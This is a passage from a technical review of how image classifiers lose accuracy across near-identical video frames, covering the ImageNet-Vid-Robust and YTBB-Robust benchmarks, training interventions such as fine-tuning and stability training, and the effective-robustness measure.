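Part of the objection treats errors as bad luck. But a still-image classifier's answer depends only on the pixels, so any change from right to wrong within a similarity set must come from the small difference between the frames. Such a change is a real failure, even if it is rare per frame. The fixed-frame test also shows that many of these failures are common to many models. However, it chooses the hardest frame out of up to 20, so it doesn't remove the effect of having many frames to choose from.

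The objection is right that the size of the drop is hard to interpret without a comparison. If there is no human score, one can compare models of equal accuracy, which would have the same drop if the score merely restated accuracy. For DPN-68b and DPN-131, a smaller and a larger network of the same family, the result depends on the benchmark. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust they get 73.7% and 74.0% of the anchors right, but their drops are 19.7 and 14.1 points, which suggests that the larger network is steadier. On YTBB-Robust the drops are 13.8 and 14.1 points, so the advantage disappears. Differences between two models can come from the particular videos in a benchmark, so a reliable comparison needs the trend across many models. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model has beyond what that trend predicts.

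## How much accuracy standard classifiers lose

Most people who run a classifier on video start with a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Shankar and colleagues downloaded several dozen such networks from a public code repository and ran each with its default settings. The networks had not been trained on the video frames, and their developers had not used any method aimed at robustness.

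### Typical drops on the two benchmarks

The table compares a few of these networks on both benchmarks. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and has only eight layers, while SqueezeNet was designed to be very small. NASNet-Large is one of the most accurate in the collection, and much of its design came from an automated search.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Drop in points | Share of original accuracy lost |
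|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | AlexNet | 49.4% | 32.0% | 17.4 | 35% |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 22% |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | NASNet-Large | 77.6% | 62.1% | 15.5 | 20% |
| YTBB-Robust | AlexNet | 45.3% | 30.5% | 14.8 | 33% |
| YTBB-Robust | SqueezeNet 1.0 | 51.1% | 33.1% | 18.0 | 35% |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-50 | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 | 23% |

ResNet-50's accuracy drops by 15 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which means that in about 166 of the 1,109 videos it classifies the anchor frame correctly but the worst neighbouring frame incorrectly. Each accuracy is uncertain by about three points either way, so the drop is far too large to be explained by which videos are in the set.

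ResNet-50's initial accuracy is about ten points lower on YTBB-Robust than on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. It loses fewer points on YTBB-Robust but almost the same share of its accuracy, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that the network is steadier on the YouTube footage.

### The headline medians

The ICCV paper's abstract reports a median accuracy drop of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust. People who cite the benchmarks are likely to repeat these numbers, but the medians calculated from the paper's own lists of models are different.

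The appendix of the December 2019 version lists every model's original accuracy, pm-10 accuracy and drop. The median drop, recalculated from those lists, is 17.0 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 14.9 on YTBB-Robust. Without the networks that had fine-tuning or other special training, the medians are 17.5 and 14.9.

| Figure | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Headline median | 16 | 10 |
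| Median of the full list | 17.0 (45 models) | 14.9 (60 models) |
| Median of plain ImageNet models in the list | 17.5 (32 models) | 14.9 (43 models) |
| Median of the rows in the ICCV summary table | 13.5 (8 rows) | 9.9 (6 rows) |

The headline figure of 10 is close to the median of the summary table, which has one row for each kind of model. The three smallest drops among its six YTBB-Robust rows belong to networks fine-tuned on video or to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. If the headline figure came from this table, half the entries behind it are not standard classifiers.

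The same explanation doesn't work for the headline median of 16, because the summary table's median on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is 13.5. The first version of the paper, from June 2019, also gave a median of 16, but its collection of models and many of the accuracies were slightly different. The 16 may be left over from that version, but this is a guess, as the paper does not explain why its headline medians differ from its lists.

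Another pair of medians in the ICCV paper has a similar problem. The text gives median drops of 15.0 and 13.2 points for networks trained only on ImageNet, but these are ResNet-50's drops in the summary table. ResNet-50 is a reasonable example, though it loses less accuracy than the typical network in the full lists.

The recounted medians of 17.5 and 14.9 points are the better guide for a network trained only on ImageNet. They change the comparison between the benchmarks more than the overall conclusion. The YouTube footage looks much easier in the headline numbers, which differ by six points, but the recounted medians differ by less than three.

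The median also depends on which models are listed. The first version of the list includes DPN-107 twice, with identical figures, and several ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. For an engineer interested in one particular network, that network's row is more useful than the median.

### Worst-frame accuracy rises in step with original accuracy

Shankar and colleagues plotted each model's original accuracy against its pm-10 accuracy. Every model's pm-10 accuracy was well below its original accuracy, and the points lay close to a straight line.

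The slope of that line matters. With a slope of exactly 1, each extra point of original accuracy would bring one extra point of pm-10 accuracy, and the drop would never change. With a steeper slope, the drop would shrink as models improved. The figures for AlexNet and NASNet-Large give a rough estimate on ImageNet-Vid-Robust:

slope ≈ (62.1 − 32.0) / (77.6 − 49.4) ≈ 1.07.

NASNet-Large's original accuracy is 28 points higher than AlexNet's, but its drop is only about two points smaller. Shankar and colleagues conclude from the whole plot that better accuracy on the anchors brings better accuracy on the worst frames but doesn't remove the drop.

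This trend can't continue up to 100% original accuracy, where the line through those two networks would still predict a drop of about 14 points. The anchors are randomly chosen frames, so a model that got all of them right would also have to get nearly all of the neighbouring frames right. The trend must therefore bend somewhere above the range of the standard networks, and the straight-line fit is of little use for predicting what a nearly perfect classifier would do.

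The line also does not show differences between individual networks. In the model list of the first version, five networks have an original accuracy of about 68% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. ResNet-50 drops 14.9 points, DPN-68 15.8, DenseNet-121 18.2, BN-Inception 19.7 and NASNet-Mobile 20.0. The gap between ResNet-50 and NASNet-Mobile is about 57 videos, which is more than chance would usually produce between two networks picked in advance, but it is weaker evidence here because these two are the extremes of the group. The difference between the two DPN networks disappeared on YTBB-Robust, which is also a reason for caution.

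Making a network deeper doesn't have a consistent effect on the drop either. In the same list, the ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers have original accuracies of 67.5%, 70.7% and 71.9%, but their drops are 14.9, 17.5 and 15.5 points. For DenseNets, the drop shrinks slightly with depth, from 18.2 points with 121 layers to 16.6 with 201. Differences this small are within the noise of the benchmark.

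### How the loss spreads over classes and time

Shankar and colleagues found that the accuracy loss of their fine-tuned ResNet-152, the best model they had at the time, was spread across most classes. A few classes were especially hard, including lion and monkey on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. They checked individual classes because a large overall drop could come from a few difficult ones, such as animals that look alike or classes that match ImageNet's categories badly.

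On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, accuracy dropped 14.4 points in total, and the median drop per class was 14.0 points. On YTBB-Robust, the total drop was 8.9 points and the median was 6.7, which suggests that some classes lost considerably more than the typical one.

ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 videos in 30 classes, or about 37 per class, which is too few to rank the classes by accuracy drop. If a class of that size loses 14 points, its measured drop could easily be eleven points higher or lower. The check also covers only a fine-tuned network. An off-the-shelf network might lose more in the classes that match ImageNet's categories badly, so its losses could vary more between classes.

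Shankar and colleagues found on both benchmarks that errors increase with distance from the anchor. This suggests that a few damaged frames don't fully explain the failures, since damaged frames would be as likely next to the anchor as ten frames away.

### Are more accurate models steadier?

Gu and colleagues found that more accurate models are also more robust on video, which seems to contradict the benchmark paper's conclusion.

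Their twelve network designs ranged from MobileNet-V1, which is small enough for phones, to the much larger Inception-ResNet-V2. They trained each design twice on the YouTube frames, once from scratch and once starting from weights trained on ImageNet, which made 24 models. The models trained from scratch were 72.5% to 80.4% accurate on the test frames, and the fine-tuned ones were 83.9% to 88.7% accurate.

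Gu and colleagues took more care than most researchers to make the comparison fair. They searched the same range of training settings for every model and prepared the training images the same way, using only random cropping and resizing. They left out the colour distortions that developers normally use to train Inception networks, because a model trained on a distortion tends to resist that distortion in particular.

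Across the 24 models, accuracy and conditional accuracy were strongly correlated. Gu and colleagues concluded that researchers should keep looking for designs and training methods that improve accuracy.

The disagreement with Shankar and colleagues mostly disappears when both results are expressed as shares. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, dividing pm-10 accuracy by original accuracy gives 0.65 for AlexNet, 0.78 for ResNet-50 and 0.80 for NASNet-Large. This ratio is roughly the share of correctly classified anchor frames for which the model also classifies every neighbouring frame correctly. By this measure, NASNet-Large is steadier than AlexNet.

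More accurate networks lose about as many percentage points as less accurate ones because they get more anchors right but fail on a smaller share of those videos. Out of 100 videos, AlexNet gets about 49 anchors right and then fails on a neighbour in 35% of those, or about 17 videos. NASNet-Large gets about 78 anchors right and fails in 20% of those, or about 16 videos.

The earlier calculation with runs of errors can turn these benchmark figures into rough estimates of conditional accuracy.

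| Model | pm-10 accuracy divided by original accuracy | Estimated conditional loss one frame away | Estimated conditional loss ten frames away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.65 | 2.1% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| NASNet-Large | 0.80 | 1.1% | 8.9% |

The estimated loss ten frames away halves between AlexNet and NASNet-Large, while the drop in accuracy shrinks only from 17.4 to 15.5 percentage points. The results for these three networks therefore support both papers. The estimates are well above the loss of about 3% that Gu and colleagues measured for their best models. The difference is plausible because those models had trained on frames from the same collection of videos.

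Accuracy on the worst frame is more useful for choosing a classifier. NASNet-Large is a better choice than AlexNet because it gets almost twice as many videos right on their worst frame. To judge whether progress on ImageNet has eliminated flicker, the drop in accuracy is more informative. It has barely changed, since nearly as many videos contain a change from right to wrong with newer classifiers as with older ones.

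The correlation that Gu and colleagues found is also to be expected even if better models have no special resistance to small changes. If a model's answers on two neighbouring frames were independent, its conditional accuracy would equal its accuracy, so a model with 88% accuracy would look more robust than one with 73%. Real answers on neighbouring frames are closely related, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The correlation therefore can't show whether accurate models flicker less than expected from their accuracy alone.

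### What a comparison of ready-made models cannot show

NASNet-Large has a different design from AlexNet, many more layers, a newer training recipe and a larger input image. Any of these could explain why its ratio is 0.80 instead of 0.65, and the benchmark paper's comparison can't separate their effects. The table therefore doesn't show that making AlexNet larger, or giving it higher-resolution images, would produce the same gain.

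Gu and colleagues removed part of this problem by using the same image preparation and the same search for training settings for all their models. But size and design still vary together across the twelve networks. Every model pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned was also more accurate than every model trained from scratch, so part of the correlation over all 24 models could come from the difference between these two groups. Pretraining might make a model steadier in some way that its accuracy doesn't capture, or it might help only by making the model more accurate.

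Nearly all of the networks in the benchmark paper were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the straight-line trend describes what happens when developers change the network and the training method but keep the data. It can't predict the effect of different training images, and it doesn't show that raising a given network's accuracy would make it steadier across frames. To test either effect, researchers have to change one part of a single network's training and measure both accuracies again.

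## Training experiments meant to reduce the loss

In the two early studies, Gu and colleagues and Shankar and colleagues each changed how particular networks were trained, then scored them again on neighbouring frames. Gu and colleagues used conditional accuracy and Shankar and colleagues used pm-10 accuracy, so a one-point gain doesn't mean the same thing in both studies.

### Penalties on weights and scores

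Gu and colleagues tried six techniques that developers already used for other purposes, mostly to keep a network from fitting its training images too closely or to defend it against adversarial examples. Several act on the logits, the raw class scores that the network then turns into percentages.

- Weight decay penalises large weights, which favours networks whose output changes less sharply.
- Label smoothing sets the training target for the right class a little below 100% and spreads the rest over the other classes.
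- Sigmoid outputs score each class separately as present or absent, so the scores no longer have to add up to 100%.
- Clean logit squeezing penalises large logits.
- Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unrelated training images.
- Adversarial logit pairing shows the network an image and an adversarially altered copy, and penalises differences between their logits.

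Gu and colleagues tried 25 settings for each technique, and every model they trained stayed within 1.2% of its original accuracy. No technique improved conditional accuracy on all twelve network designs. Adversarial logit pairing improved it by 0.8% on MobileNet-V1, and weight decay improved it by 1.2% on ResNet-152. On VGG19, clean logit pairing improved it by 1.0% and clean logit squeezing improved it by 1.3%.

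A 1% gain isn't negligible on this score, since the best models lose only about 3%. But testing six techniques on twelve designs gives 72 combinations, and a few would improve by chance even if no technique worked. Accuracy could also have risen by up to 1.2%, and conditional accuracy tends to rise with it.

Techniques that mainly make a network less confident are unlikely to reduce flicker much. The prediction is the class with the highest score, and halving every logit doesn't change which class that is. To stop flicker, training has to change which class scores highest on the neighbouring frame.

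### Distorted training photographs

Shankar and colleagues also tested whether compression damage explains the drop. If it does, a network that has seen similar damage during training should lose less accuracy. They used ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet photographs with one kind of distortion from Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection. The table shows some of the results from the appendix to the December 2019 version of their paper. Shot noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, and impulse noise is scattered black, white or coloured pixels.

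| Distortion in training | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: original / pm-10 | Drop in points | YTBB-Robust: original / pm-10 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (downloaded network) | 67.5% / 52.5% | 15.0 | 57.0% / 43.8% | 13.2 |
| None ("regular") | not listed | | 58.0% / 42.9% | 15.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 67.4% / 50.6% | 16.8 | 60.2% / 45.7% | 14.5 |
| Shot noise | 66.5% / 51.1% | 15.4 | 61.3% / 46.4% | 14.9 |
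| Impulse noise | 67.7% / 50.2% | 17.5 | 60.6% / 45.5% | 15.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 67.7% / 52.5% | 15.2 | 57.5% / 41.8% | 15.7 |
| JPEG compression | 68.8% / 53.2% | 15.6 | 62.3% / 45.7% | 16.6 |

None of the distortions made the drop clearly smaller. Shankar and colleagues report median drops of 15.6 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 16.6 points on YTBB-Robust, but both figures are the drops of the JPEG network. The median of the seven distorted networks is also 15.6 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and it is 15.7 on YTBB-Robust.

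On the YouTube footage, the result depends on the baseline. The downloaded ResNet-50 has an unusually small drop there, so every distortion seems to do harm by comparison. The network marked "regular" appears to have been trained the same way as the others but without a distortion, which would make it a fairer baseline. Compared with that network, training with noise or JPEG compression raises original accuracy by two to four points and pm-10 accuracy by about three, and the drop stays about the same. These distortions may help a network recognise YouTube frames a little better, but they don't make it noticeably more consistent across near-identical frames.

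The result is weak evidence against compression as a cause of flicker, because JPEG compresses each picture separately, whereas video compression copies parts of one frame into another. It agrees with the experiment that removed i-frames, b-frames or p-frames, which gave no good reason to blame compression.

Gu and colleagues had found a closer link between video and changes of colour. Across their 24 models, conditional accuracy on neighbouring frames correlated at 0.96 with conditional accuracy after a change in colour saturation, at 0.97 after a small shift of the image, and at only 0.40 after JPEG compression. They suggested that researchers without suitable footage could use changes in saturation and hue instead.

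Taori and colleagues tested a model trained on saturation changes. A change in saturation lowered its accuracy by only 1%, compared with 12% for a baseline model, but it still lost 18% on video and was no more robust there than a baseline. Taori and colleagues point to accuracy as one likely reason that scores on saturation and video are correlated. More accurate models do better on both, so the two scores rise together even if improving one does nothing for the other.

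### One adversarially trained network

Shankar and colleagues also tested a ResNeXt-101, a 101-layer relative of ResNet that was then the most resistant network on ImageNet to attacks that change every pixel slightly. Its developers had used adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to cause the most error. If resistance to such attacks carried over to natural changes, this network should lose less accuracy between frames.

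On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, its accuracy falls from 54.3% to 40.8%, a drop of 13.5 points. The appendix also gives 13.5, but the summary table gives 12.4. On YTBB-Robust, its accuracy falls from 53.6% to 43.2%, a drop of 10.4 points.

Shankar and colleagues call the gain modest, about three points over models of similar original accuracy. The appendix supports that estimate for ImageNet-Vid-Robust. VGG11, a plain 11-layer network, gets 57.3% of the anchors right, three points more than the adversarially trained network, but 41.3% of the worst frames. The gain looks larger on the YouTube footage, where VGG13 gets 54.2% of the anchors right but 37.7% of the worst frames, 5.5 points fewer than the adversarially trained network.

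On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the robust network loses much more accuracy than it gains in robustness. An ordinary ResNeXt-101 gets 73.3% of the anchors and 57.2% of the worst frames right, so someone who cares about the worst frame would do better with ordinary training. The comparison is imperfect because the robust network also has extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal signals. One network can't show what adversarial training does in general, but the 204-model comparison by Taori and colleagues averages over many such models.

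Measurements by Gu and colleagues may explain why the protection doesn't carry over well. In 10,000 pairs of frames a fifteenth of a second apart, the pixel that changed most in each pair changed by an average of 213 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers usually limit adversarial changes to 16 or less, and only 1.6% of the pairs stayed within that limit.

### Fine-tuning on labelled video

Networks trained on photographs get few examples of motion blur or video compression, and they have to use ImageNet's narrow classes. Fine-tuning on labelled video addresses both problems. For ImageNet-Vid, Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes over all of the roughly 1.18 million frames in the 4,000 training videos. For the YouTube footage, they used the anchor frames that Gu and colleagues had set aside for training.

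The table compares networks before and after fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Network | Original accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | AlexNet | 49.4% → 57.3% | 32.0% → 43.6% | 17.4 → 13.7 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | VGG16 | 66.4% → 78.0% | 47.4% → 61.0% | 19.0 → 17.0 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-50 | 67.5% → 80.8% | 52.5% → 65.7% | 15.0 → 15.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-152 | 72.8% → 84.8% | 57.0% → 70.2% | 15.8 → 14.6 |
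| YTBB-Robust | AlexNet | 45.3% → 80.6% | 30.5% → 64.4% | 14.8 → 16.2 |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-18 | 54.4% → 88.0% | 38.1% → 76.2% | 16.3 → 11.8 |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-50 | 57.0% → 91.4% | 43.8% → 82.0% | 13.2 → 9.4 |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-152 | 60.8% → 92.9% | 46.5% → 84.7% | 14.3 → 8.2 |

Fine-tuning improved worst-frame accuracy more than any other change in the two studies. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 13 points on both the anchor frames and the worst frames, so the drop between them stayed the same. As a share of anchor accuracy, the drop fell from 22% to 19%. This share fell for every network that Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned, including AlexNet on YTBB-Robust, whose drop in points grew.

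Most of this improvement on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is what a more accurate network would show anyway. A straight line through the untuned AlexNet and NASNet-Large relates pm-10 accuracy to original accuracy. It predicts a pm-10 accuracy of 65.5% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50, which scored 65.7%, and 69.8% for the fine-tuned ResNet-152, which scored 70.2%. Only the fine-tuned AlexNet scored clearly above the line, by about three points.

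It is a little surprising that fine-tuning on every frame didn't help more. The ImageNet-Vid training videos average about 300 frames each, many of them nearly identical and with the same label, so the network was trained on many examples of neighbouring frames that should be classified the same way. But these examples came from only 4,000 videos, and what the network learned from them apparently didn't transfer well to new ones.

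The drops of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 shrank more on YouTube. One reason may be that the YouTube training frames were more varied. There were far fewer of them, but each came from a different shot. Another reason may be that these two networks got over 90% of the YouTube anchors right, which leaves less room for errors on neighbouring frames.

Shankar and colleagues also tested whether extra supervision, in the form of boxes drawn around the objects, would help. They trained an object detector, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 inside it, on ImageNet-Vid and used the class of its most confident box as the label for the whole frame. The detector's original accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 80.8% for the classifier, and its accuracy dropped by 12.3 points instead of 15.1. They treat the difference as within the error of the test. Accuracy on the worst frames was almost the same, 65.4% for the detector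 and 65.7% for the classifier, so the boxes brought no practical gain.

### Training on the worst frame

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a network for being right on the average frame, but pm-10 accuracy depends on the worst one. Shankar and colleagues therefore tried using the worst frame as the training signal, as adversarial training does with the worst altered image. In the ICCV version, they replace the usual loss L for a frame x with label y by

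L̂(f(x), y) = max { L(f(z), y) : z in Nₖ(x) },

where Nₖ(x) contains the frames within k positions of x that have the same label. At each step, the network looks at the frames around x, finds the one with the largest loss, and adjusts its weights to do better on that frame.

| ResNet-50 | Original accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Drop in points | Share of original accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
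| ImageNet only | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 22% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on video | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 | 19% |
| Fine-tuning with the worst-frame loss | 36.2% | 29.8% | 6.4 | 18% |

The drop fell from 15.1 to 6.4 points, but the network became much less accurate. Shankar and colleagues report losses of 31.3 points in original accuracy and 22.7 points in pm-10 accuracy. They measure these losses against the network trained only on ImageNet, but they measure the improvement in the drop against the ordinarily fine-tuned network. Compared with the fine-tuned network, the losses are 44.6 and 35.9 points.

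They think the smaller drop makes the loss promising. But the last column of the table shows that, of the anchors each network classified correctly, the worst-frame network failed on about as large a share as the ordinarily fine-tuned one. Its drop was smaller mostly because it classified fewer anchors correctly in the first place.

The worst-frame method still has some merit. Weak networks normally lose a larger share of their accuracy than strong ones, and the ResNet-50 trained on altered contrast, which has a similar original accuracy of 38.3%, loses 39%. The worst-frame network loses a smaller share than that. But a small drop is easy to get if accuracy doesn't matter, since a classifier that gave every frame the same label would never change its answer.

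The result is odd because the worst-frame loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss on the same frame. A network that made the worst-frame loss small would therefore be accurate on ordinary frames too, with no need for a trade-off. Yet pm-10 accuracy, which the method was meant to raise, fell by more than half. Shankar and colleagues don't explain the failure in the main text, but the formula suggests some possible causes.

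Bad training frames are one possible explanation. The test frames had passed human review, but the training neighbours only had to have the same label. Taking the maximum tends to pick out frames that are mislabelled or badly blurred. In ordinary fine-tuning, a mislabelled frame counts once per pass. With k = 10, it can be the worst frame in its own neighbourhood and in those of up to 20 neighbours, so it can count 21 times per pass. The benchmark reviewers rejected 16% of the anchor frames in the validation videos. If the training videos are similar, bad frames could have had a large effect.

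The difficulty of the examples may also have contributed. A network trained only on the hardest frame of every group gets few easy examples, and it may never learn the basic classes well enough to handle the hard cases. Developers could test both explanations with little effort, either by reviewing a sample of the training neighbours or by starting with ordinary fine-tuning and introducing the worst-frame loss gradually.

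### Penalising a change of answer

Stability training is an older and gentler method. Zheng and colleagues, who published the fox example in 2016, kept the ordinary loss on the original image and added a penalty for giving a different output on a slightly altered copy:

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′)).

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, x′ is the copy, D measures how far apart the network's outputs for the image and its copy are, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Each copy is the original image with a small random number added to every pixel (Gaussian noise). For classification, D is smallest when the network gives both versions the same class with full confidence.

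Stability training never requires the network to match the correct label on the noisy copy. Zheng and colleagues had tried training on noisy copies with labels, but this made the network worse at its main task. On a test of ranking similar images, the score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 and then 5,065 as the noise grew. They began stability training only after the network had learned its ordinary task, and they adjusted only its last layers, which limited the extra computation.

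Stability training barely changed an Inception network's accuracy on ImageNet, which was 77.9% with it and 77.8% without. On heavily compressed copies of the same photographs (JPEG quality 10), it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9%. At quality 50, where compression does little damage, the gain was only 0.6 points.

Zheng and colleagues report no accuracy on video, where neighbouring frames differ more through movement than through noise. Small random crops are the closest thing they tested to a moving camera. In the ranking test, stability training raised the score by 24 on cropped images and by 56 on the originals, so the gap between the two widened slightly. But it did help with crops in a separate test of finding near-duplicate images. It is therefore hard to predict from these results whether stability training would make a classifier more consistent on video.

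In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared stability training with ordinary data augmentation on ImageNet. They found that stability training did as well or better on particular distortions and protected the network more consistently against distortions that hadn't appeared in training. Their tests also used altered photographs.

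In a variant of this approach, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time in Static Classifiers*, replace the single noisy copy with a simulated clip, made by gradually changing one photograph's rotation, position, brightness and blur. They keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a small classifier on top of it, with a penalty for abrupt changes in prediction along the clip. They test the method on telling apart closely related classes, such as breeds of dog, and on spotting unusual events in video. Neither test measures how often a classifier keeps the right label from one frame to the next.

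### Learning from unlabelled video

The most direct way to teach a network that neighbouring frames belong together is to train it on a lot of real video, which doesn't require labels. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances*, trained a ResNet-50 on 3.7 million YouTube videos. The training pulled together the network's internal descriptions of frames from the same shot and pushed apart those from different shots. The network also had to predict later shots of a video from earlier ones. The version they tested for flicker learned from labelled ImageNet photographs at the same time.

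Tschannen and colleagues expected their network's predictions to be stable across neighbouring frames, and tested this on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The network's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 46.3%, a drop of 15.9 points, while that of a network trained only on ImageNet fell from 68.0% to 49.9%, a drop of 18.1. They describe their network as slightly more robust, but say the difference is within the error bars.

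The video-trained network's accuracy dropped 2.2 points less than the other network's, but this seems to be weak evidence that training on video helped. The video-trained network was less accurate on both the anchors and the worst frames, and it kept 74% of its original accuracy compared with 73% for the other network. The drops of two ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet differed by more than 2.2 points. Those two had almost the same original accuracy, but the one that Shankar and colleagues downloaded fell only 15.0 points from 67.5%.

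The interval between sampled frames may partly explain the disappointing results. Tschannen and colleagues took one frame per second, so successive training frames were about three times as far apart in time as an anchor and its most distant neighbour in the benchmark. The network learned to connect views of a scene that had visibly changed, which is a different task from classifying nearly identical frames consistently.

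In *Representation learning from videos in-the-wild*, Romijnders, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) added an object detector to the earlier method. The detector locates and names the objects in each frame, and training makes the network's descriptions of objects with the same name more similar, even when the objects come from different videos. They report better results than the earlier method on all eight of their robustness tests, four of which are the original and pm-10 accuracies on the two video benchmarks. But the extended method also did better on sets of unrelated photographs, so the higher pm-10 accuracies may only reflect a network that is more accurate in general.

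## The 204-model comparison of robustness interventions

In most of the training experiments, the method changed a network's single-frame and worst-frame accuracy together, so it was hard to tell whether it affected flicker itself. Taori and colleagues addressed this by comparing far more models. They first measured how accuracy under a distribution shift rises with ordinary accuracy across standard classifiers, then looked for models that did better than this relationship predicts.

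### The models and the test conditions

The testbed contains 204 classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Taori and colleagues sort them into 78 standard models trained on the usual ImageNet photographs without specifically targeting robustness, 86 models with a robustness intervention, and 30 models trained on substantially more data.

These numbers add up to 194 rather than 204. The paper's list of models marks 88 as standard instead of 78, which would give the right total. The 78 may be a typo, or it may leave out some unusual entries, such as the eight ResNet-50s trained on only part of ImageNet.

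The 86 interventions are a mixed group, and counting them from the list shows which ideas it covers best.

| Intervention | Models | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliasing | 27 | Adds smoothing filters where the network shrinks its internal image, so that small shifts matter less |
| Adversarial training and related methods | 16 | Trains on images with worst-case or random pixel changes |
| Synthetic distortions | 14 | Trains on photographs with added noise, blur, fog, JPEG damage and the like |
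| AdvProp | 9 | Adds adversarial images to ordinary training but processes them partly separately |
| CutMix, mixup and Cutout | 7 | Removes patches from photographs or combines two photographs |
| Rotation | 6 | Trains on rotated and shifted photographs |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 4 | Trains on mixtures of distortions, or on distortions that a second network produces |
| Stylised images | 3 | Trains on photographs repainted in the style of artworks |

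Anti-aliasing most directly targets the instability that video exposes. The comparison includes 27 anti-aliased models, made from nine networks with three filter sizes each, so almost a third of the interventions use this one technique.

The 30 models trained on more data used sources such as a billion Instagram images, JFT-300M (a private Google collection of 300 million images), or the full ImageNet collection of roughly 22,000 classes.

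The large majority of the 213 test conditions are synthetic corruptions, because the testbed has 38 kinds and applies most of them at five levels of severity. Only a few conditions use unmodified photographs or video frames.

### Two different tests on the same videos

Taori and colleagues use the two video benchmarks in two ways, and the results mean different things.

The first is the consistency shift, from the anchor frames to the worst frames, which measures flicker.

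The second is a dataset shift. The test compares accuracy on ImageNet photographs with accuracy on the anchor frames, without their neighbours, using only the ImageNet classes that match the video classes. It measures how well a model trained on photographs handles video frames in general, including blur, compression and the imperfect match between the two sets of classes.

A method can do well on the second test without reducing flicker. In the paper's appendix, training a ResNet-50 with JPEG compression raises its accuracy on the YTBB-Robust anchors by 6.3 points. Training with a combination of noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression adds 5.0 points, and training with noise alone adds 4.0. These are gains on single frames. Shankar and colleagues also found that the network trained with JPEG compression did better on the YouTube anchors, but it lost as much accuracy between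 the anchor and the worst frame as it did without that training.

The trend across standard models is also less reliable for the YouTube anchors. ImageNet accuracy explains 95% of the variation in accuracy on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors, but 83% on the YTBB-Robust anchors. Taori and colleagues attribute this to the poor match between YouTube and ImageNet classes and the small size of the video sets.

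### Effective robustness and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues introduce two measures that use accuracy on the standard test (acc₁) and on the shifted test (acc₂). For the consistency shift, acc₁ is original accuracy and acc₂ is pm-10 accuracy.

Effective robustness, a model's margin over the trend, is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

The function β gives the accuracy that a standard model with the same acc₁ would have on the shifted test. To find it, Taori and colleagues convert every accuracy p to the logit scale, ln(p/(1−p)), and fit a straight line through the standard models. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

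Relative robustness compares a model f′, which has had an intervention, with the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

The logit scale solves a problem with the plain straight line through AlexNet and NASNet-Large, which still predicted a drop of about 14 points for a model that gets every anchor right. On the logit scale, the same two networks give this rough line for ImageNet-Vid-Robust:

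ln(q/(1−q)) ≈ 0.985 · ln(p/(1−p)) − 0.73,

where p is original accuracy and q is the predicted pm-10 accuracy. This means that a standard model's odds of getting through a whole similarity set are about half its odds of getting the anchor right. The predicted drop is about 17 points at 70% original accuracy, 5 points at 95% and only about one point at 99%.

The table applies this line to four networks from the training experiments. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to all the standard models, so their values would differ somewhat.

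| Network (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | Original accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Predicted pm-10 accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary fine-tuning on video | 80.8% | 65.7% | 66.5% | −0.8 | +13.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained on altered contrast | 38.3% | 23.3% | 23.2% | +0.1 | −29.2 |
| ResNet-50, worst-frame loss | 36.2% | 29.8% | 21.6% | +8.2 | −22.7 |
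| ResNeXt-101, adversarial training | 54.3% | 40.8% | 36.3% | +4.5 | −16.4 |

Fine-tuning on video is by far the most useful of the four changes, although it has no effective robustness here. The worst-frame loss has the highest effective robustness but makes the classifier much worse.

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to explain why they need two measures. Under a distribution shift, the first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the second's from 90% to 76%. They would like to call the first more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14, even though the second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test. Relative to the approximate trend line for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the first model would be about 10 points above and the second about 5 points below. If the first model were the result of applying an intervention to the second, its relative robustness would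 be −1 point.

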